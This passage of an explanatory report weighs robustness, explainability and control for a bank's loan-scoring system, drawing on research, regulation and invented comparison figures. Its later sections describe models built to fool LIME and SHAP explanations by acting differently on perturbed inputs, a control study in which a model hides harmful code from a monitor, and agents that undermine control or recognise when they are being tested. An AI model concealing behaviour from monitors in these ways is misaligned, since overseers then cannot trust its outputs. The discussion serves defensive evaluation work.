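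Developers can make the model itself smoother. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) did this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Large steps tend to lead to solutions where the loss changes less abruptly as the parameters change, and the researchers argue that gradients then also change less abruptly with the input. The table gives their results for one network on Imagenette, a small set of photographs. Sensitivity is how far an attacker can turn the explanation's direction, on a scale from 0 to about 2.

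| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Direct penalty on the gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The direct penalty took about four times as long to train, while the high learning rate added almost no training time. On this test, explanations could be made stable without losing accuracy. The team trained its models from scratch on small datasets, so the result may not apply to large pretrained models. Explanations based on a Transformer's attention also often didn't benefit. Replacing the standard attention calculation helped, but it prevents developers from reusing existing trained weights.

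Mehrpanah and colleagues also warn that a network can score well on stability and still be inaccurate. When they smoothed a trained network by replacing one of its components, sensitivity fell to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

### Models built to hide what they use

Developers can manipulate explanations too. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, both alter an input many times and measure how the output changes. Dylan Slack and colleagues pointed out in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that the altered inputs often don't resemble real data. A dishonest developer can therefore build a model that treats real people one way and the altered inputs another. The explanation then describes the model's harmless behaviour on the altered inputs, even if the model discriminates against real applicants.

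Slack and colleagues used tabular records of criminal defendants, similar to the bank's data, so the problem isn't limited to photographs. Randomly changing the input wouldn't expose the trick either, because the false explanation can stay the same when the input changes.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a defence that checks for abnormal outputs on the altered inputs. It reduced the effect of the attack on several real datasets and worked better for SHAP than for LIME, whose altered inputs are less realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack. A determined developer could still find a better way to disguise the model, so the bank should also check explanations against real applications. It can use its decision records for this, because they show how the model treated people when nobody was testing it.

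### Which effects hold for which data

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews how five properties of AI systems, including robustness and explainability, affect one another. The review deliberately covers only harmful effects, so it can't show how common helpful ones are. Cresswell accepts that adversarial training often makes an image model's features easier to interpret. Cresswell adds that in other kinds of data, robust features don't match human perception in the same way, and adversarial training can make a model's behaviour harder to explain.

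The evidence for this contrast is thin. Cresswell cites two papers showing that attacks easily fool reading-comprehension and speech-to-text systems, but neither measured whether robust training made a model more or less readable.

The review cites no evidence that robust training makes models of tabular data easier to understand. Such training may not help, because it favours columns that applicants can't easily change, whether or not those columns make sense to a loan officer. For example, how long someone has had the same phone number might be hard to fake and predict repayment well, but the officer would not know why. The bank therefore has little evidence that robust training would make its model clearer, though it has good evidence that someone could manipulate its explanations.

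### When an explanation counts as evidence

Suppose a fraudster's application contains regular transfers from a friend, which the bank's system wrongly counts as salary. The officer would catch this if the explanation listed the transfers as the main reason for approval. But if the fraudster can change a few other details so that the explanation lists his time in the job instead, the system still approves him and the officer has no reason to check the transfers. A test of the model's decisions alone would miss this manipulation because the decision stays the same.

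Her control over the system therefore depends on robust explanations. Robustness also depends on understanding, because a test covers only the changes that somebody thought to try. Researchers who worked out how a model's bracket-counting circuit operates could predict inputs that the model would get wrong. Similarly, an officer who knows that a model relies on transfers knows what to test next.

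The bank can check its explanations before it relies on them:

1. Take 200 real applications and make changes that an applicant could make, such as rewording a job description or moving a transfer by a day.
2. Keep the cases in which both the decision and the score stay almost the same, and count how often the three most important features change.
3. Separately, compare the explanations with how the system treated similar real applicants, to catch a stable explanation that is false.

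Testing random changes is only a start. A fraudster will look for the most damaging change, so the bank should also have a specialist search for it. Cresswell notes that a standard method of protecting the privacy of the person behind an input adds randomness to the explanation, so even an identical file gets a different explanation each time. The bank could generate each explanation once and store it in the decision record. The applicant and the officer would then see the same reasons, but those reasons would be no more accurate.

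## Choosing levels of all three for one system

The bank can test its explanations, logs and defences, but it can't work out from the results how good each one needs to be. It can't maximise all three properties, because some improvements in one make another worse. Laws and official guidance leave most of this choice to the people who build and use the system.

### What the official texts ask for

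The AI Act requires "sufficiently transparent" operation and "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical levels. Article 9, on risk management, is the closest the Act comes to a rule about conflicts between these requirements. Under it, providers must consider how the requirements interact when applied together, as Schnurr (2025) notes in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. The Act does not specify what to do if two of them conflict.

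NIST discusses such conflicts more openly. It writes that an analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to settle it, because that depends on the values at stake. It says that people should choose the measures and thresholds, and that an organisation should settle the conflict in a transparent and justifiable way.

Under the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, developers should identify the interests involved, acknowledge the conflict between them, assess how each option would affect people's fundamental rights, and document the reasons for their choice. Whoever makes the choice is accountable for it and has to keep reviewing it. If no option is ethically acceptable, nobody should use the system in that form. The guidelines are voluntary, but on this point they are stricter than NIST's framework.

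Sanderson and colleagues warn that developers may settle conflicts between principles haphazardly by letting one dominate. Requiring a bank to document what it gave up, and why, makes it harder for the bank to do this by accident.

### A proposed floor for accuracy

Schnurr suggests how to make "appropriate" accuracy concrete. A high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as the ordinary software people commonly use for it, if that software is better than people. If other AI systems already do the task, they count too, but only at a level that has been established for some time and is not exceptional. A provider whose system falls short could still sell it by proving that its benefits to society outweigh the risks. (CERRE's members include Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the project or contributed to it, though Schnurr alone is responsible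 for the views.)

The proposal is hard to apply to loans because the bank never learns whether the people its officers declined would have repaid, so it can't fully measure the officers' accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide a group for whom the system does worse than a person would. The proposal covers only accuracy, but the bank could extend it to attacks by giving its officers the same forged files it uses to test the system.

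Schnurr would require less transparency. He argues that good documentation usually lets deployers interpret the output well enough, and that standards should require readable models or post-hoc explanations only in fields where an analysis shows they are needed and would work. One of his reasons is that readable models are generally less accurate, which is doubtful for tabular data like the bank's. As an alternative, he suggests telling users how uncertain the system is about each output. If the officer sees that a score of 0.31 could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 0.60, she knows to open the file, even if she can't follow the model.

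### Standards that are still missing

Providers might look for the numbers in the harmonised standards, the European standards written for the Act, such as the draft on logging, but work on these fell far behind schedule. The European Commission requested them in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and its sister organisation for electrical standards, CENELEC, announced that if the public consultation on a draft goes well, they will skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. A first edition may therefore come out with faults that reviewers have already reported.

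In June 2026, the two organisations approved the first standard written for the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It covers quality management, meaning a company's internal processes. A July overview from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), and CEN's project pages show that the standards on the properties themselves are less advanced.

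| Subject | Standard | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, in consultation since 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, in consultation since 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Work began on 4 August 2026 |

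The robustness standard is furthest behind, because CEN began work on it only 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. The title alone may not be enough to identify it, since a German catalogue still lists CEN's Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract describes a standard on transparency.

The European Commission must review each standard before it can be cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this review starts only after publication.

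Even the finished standards may contain few thresholds, so the bank will probably have to set most of its own levels. Under the logging draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the provider must determine a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and the kinds of harm it could cause. Schnurr doubts that a general standard could specify much more, because a measure that suits a medical device may be useless for a lender. He would like separate standards for each field.

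### Two ways to choose

The bank can rule out some designs without making value judgements. One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so the bank can discard every dominated design. The remaining designs form the *Pareto frontier*. There are usually several, and the frontier doesn't show which of them to prefer.

To choose among them, the bank can set a minimum for every measure except one and then make that one as high as possible:

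maximise f₁(x) subject to f₂(x) ≥ m₂, f₃(x) ≥ m₃, f₄(x) ≥ m₄

Here x is a design, f₁ to f₄ are its scores on four measures, and m₂ to m₄ are the minimums.

Suppose the bank is comparing four designs: a scorecard, boosted trees, boosted trees trained to resist attacks ("hardened trees" below), and a language model that reads the documents and passes figures to a scoring model. All the numbers are invented.

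| Design (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Explanation fidelity | Decisions that can be replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 84% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 91% | 52% | 93% | 99% |
| Hardened trees | 88% | 72% | 91% | 99% |
| Language model | 87% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The hardened trees beat the language model on all four measures, so the bank can drop the language model. Repeatable arithmetic might raise the language model's replay share to 99%, but the hardened trees would still dominate it. Each of the other three designs is better than its rivals on at least one measure, so all three are on the frontier.

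Suppose the bank requires at least 70% accuracy under attack, 90% fidelity and 95% of decisions replayable, and wants the highest clean accuracy within those limits. The boosted trees miss the requirement for accuracy under attack. The scorecard and the hardened trees meet all three requirements, and the bank chooses the hardened trees because their clean accuracy is 88%, compared with 84% for the scorecard.

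If the bank changes the minimum for attacks and leaves the other two alone, the choice changes as follows:

| Minimum accuracy under attack | Choice | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 52% or less | Boosted trees | 91% |
| Above 52%, up to 72% | Hardened trees | 88% |
| Above 72%, up to 76% | Scorecard | 84% |
| Above 76% | None | |

Managers don't need to settle whether the minimum should be 55% or 70%, because either would lead the bank to buy the same system. But raising the minimum from 70% to 75% would lower clean accuracy by four points, which means 24 more wrong decisions among the day's 600 applications if nobody attacks. If the minimum is above 76%, the bank has to find a better design, lower the minimum and explain why, or leave the work to its officers.

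The other minimums can change the choice too. If the bank required 95% fidelity, only the scorecard would pass. If it also adopted Schnurr's floor, and its officers were right 85% of the time without the system, the scorecard would fall one point short and no design would qualify.

### Where a minimum comes from

A minimum of 70% is arbitrary unless the bank can justify it. To justify a minimum for attacks, the bank can start from the cost of mistakes. The hardened trees are three points less accurate than the boosted trees on ordinary applications and 20 points more accurate on attacked ones. If every mistake costs the same, the hardened trees are better only when attackers alter more than 13% of applications, or 78 a day. If a successful attack costs 20 times as much as an ordinary mistake, they are cheaper from five attacks a day. A bank that expects ten attacks a day therefore has a good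 reason to exclude the boosted trees.

The minimum for replay has to be justified differently, because the bank's savings elsewhere don't reduce a declined applicant's loss. A minimum of 95% means the bank may be unable to replay up to 30 decisions a day. It might accept this if the 30 are clear approvals, but probably not if they are the refusals people are most likely to contest. In that case, a separate minimum for refusals of, say, 99% would make sense.

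The bank also has to allow for error in its tests. If it measured the hardened trees' 72% on 200 attacked files, the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower, so the design might not meet the minimum of 70%. With 2,000 files, the margin shrinks to about two points, which is just small enough to show that the design meets the minimum.

### What a weighted sum can hide

Many organisations would instead give each measure a weight, add up the weighted scores and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose the bank gives clean accuracy a weight of 0.7 and the other three measures 0.1 each.

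| Design (invented figures) | Weighted total |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 88.1 |
| Hardened trees | 87.8 |
| Scorecard | 86.4 |
| Language model | 81.9 |

The boosted trees win with a total of 88.1, but that total doesn't show that they get almost half of the attacked applications wrong. With these weights, a gain of one point in clean accuracy makes up for a loss of seven points under attack. A design with 98.5% clean accuracy and no resistance to attacks would score higher than the boosted trees if its other two scores were the same.

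Small changes in the weights can also change the result. If the bank moves 0.05 of the weight from replay to accuracy under attack, the hardened trees come first, with 86.5 against 85.8. With equal weights, the scorecard comes first by a wide margin. A manager who already prefers one option can probably find reasonable-looking weights that rank it first.

Adding the measures together makes sense when they share a unit, as the costs of fraud and of ordinary mistakes do. It makes little sense when an explanation misleads an applicant, because less fraud doesn't compensate her. NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which fits setting minimums better than adding up totals. The bank could use both methods by removing every design that fails a minimum and then comparing the rest by cost.

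### Different information for different people

The bank can remove part of the conflict between transparency and security through *graded access*, which gives each group the information it needs for its role. NIST describes meaningful transparency in a similar way, and the AI Act already partly works like this. As Schnurr explains, authorities can see the full technical documentation, while deployers get a selection from it in the instructions for use. This selection can protect trade secrets but must be detailed enough to be useful. Authorities may also demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to check compliance and have found the other tests and documents insufficient.

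For the bank's system, the levels might look like this:

| Who | What they get | What they do not get |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, test results in summary | The threshold, the weights, attacks that worked |
| A declined applicant | The reasons for her refusal, her own data and record, a change that would have led to approval | Other people's records |
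| An auditor | The model and a sample of records in a secure room, and permission to run any test | Copies to take away |
| A regulator | Everything, on request | |

A fraudster would learn little useful from the bank's website, while an auditor could still test the model for discrimination. Graded access also helps protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, since the auditor can examine records that the applicant may not see.

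Giving different audiences different levels of detail does not resolve conflicts inside the model. If training against attacks lowers accuracy on clean inputs by three points, the loss is the same whoever reads the documentation, and repeatable answers still need extra computing. Information can also still leak, because applicants can pool their refusal letters. And the public has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the bank for her next contract.

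A regulator can investigate a system using records that the public cannot see. In November 2019, a software developer complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. Outsiders could not tell whether the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, discriminated against women. New York's Department of Financial Services obtained the bank's records and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021, it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised how little the bank had told its customers. The regulator's access settled the question after 16 months, but customers had needed a better explanation from the start.

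Auditors with special access also find problems. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies used, and only three met all its basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses such as poor checks for bias or inadequate control over who could access the system.

The public level works badly if nobody enforces it. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers decide whether the law covers their tool, so an applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at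 least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

None of these cases compares graded access with full publication, so they can't show which works better. They suggest, though, that the upper levels help little unless someone has the time and skill to use them.

### What automated cars have to record

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, settles part of this choice for carmakers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Every car with such a system must have a *data storage system for automated driving*, which is separate from the recorder that captures the car's speed and braking in the seconds around a crash.

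The storage system makes an entry whenever one of these things happens:

- someone switches the automated system on or off, or the driver overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the system begins to bring the car to a safe stop because the driver has not responded
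- the car detects a collision, or the crash recorder is triggered
- the system or the car has a severe failure

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to within a second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version the car was running. The data has to survive a serious crash, stay readable without the car's main power, and be protected against manipulation. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. National law determines who may read the entries.

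The record is short because it only has to show whether the driver or the system was in control. It includes no camera images, so it can't show why a car failed to notice a motorcycle. One second is also a long time on a motorway, where a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. But the record protects the driver's privacy better than a full recording would, and manufacturers, insurers and police all know what to expect from it.

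The bank could apply the idea to its own handovers by logging every time the system passes a file to an officer, an officer overrides the system or someone pauses it, each with a reason from a fixed list. This log would quickly show who was in charge of any application at any moment, though it would not replace the full decision record.

### When control is still missing

A design can pass every minimum in the bank's table without a working pause button. Other lists of requirements therefore include control separately. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agreement on research priorities with more than 100 contributors, lists ten principles for managing AI agents, with interruptibility and human oversight as separate items alongside auditability, legibility and resilience to attacks.

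The bank can add a column for this. It might press pause 100 times in the middle of a batch and require that no letter goes out more than a minute after each press. A document check isn't enough. Buscemi and colleagues divide ways of verifying compliance into *controls*, which examine procedures and safeguards, and *tests*, which measure what the system does. They class manual override as a control, so an assessor might confirm that the pause button exists without finding out about the overnight print job.

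A more radical objection is that no list of minimums would be enough. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI. He points out that nobody has proved the problem solvable, even in principle, and he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. One of his arguments uses a self-driving car whose passenger says "stop". If the car obeys literally, it may stop in the middle of a motorway, whereas a car that decides for itself what the passenger needs may be safer but leaves the passenger no longer in control. He also describes a paradox in which a machine ordered to disobey breaks the order whether it obeys or disobeys.

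The paradox is the easiest part to answer because ISO/IEC's definition of control covers only feasible instructions. An order that nobody could carry out doesn't test whether the officer can pause the system.

The bank can also learn less from the worst case than it seems. A method that controlled a superintelligence would probably work on simpler systems, but a proof that no such method exists would not show that simpler systems are uncontrollable. Yampolskiy himself accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. The bank's scorecard is much closer to that program than to a superintelligence.

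Partial control can be worth having too, because most wrong loan decisions can be corrected. If the pause works 99 times in 100, the officers can repair the damage from the one failure by writing to the people affected. Yampolskiy argues that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake, which is a good argument when mistakes cannot be undone.

Yampolskiy also quotes a warning by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky against declaring the problem impossible too soon. Such a claim covers every method anyone will ever think of, so one working method would refute it. Yampolskiy wants to prove the impossibility where he can, but much of his case is informal.

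Some researchers measure how much control people can keep, leaving aside the question of full control. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research had one model write programs and assumed it was trying to hide harmful code in them. They tested how often a weaker, trusted model and a small number of human checks would catch the harmful code. These tests can't guarantee anything about a future superintelligence, but they give developers a number to compare with a minimum level of control.

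That number may not stay valid, however. Bengio and colleagues report that behaviour that undermines control is already a major difficulty in safety testing, and that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to check the oversight. If the bank replaced its hardened trees with a team of agents, it would have to repeat its control tests. It should also trust a good result less, because an agent may recognise that it is being tested.
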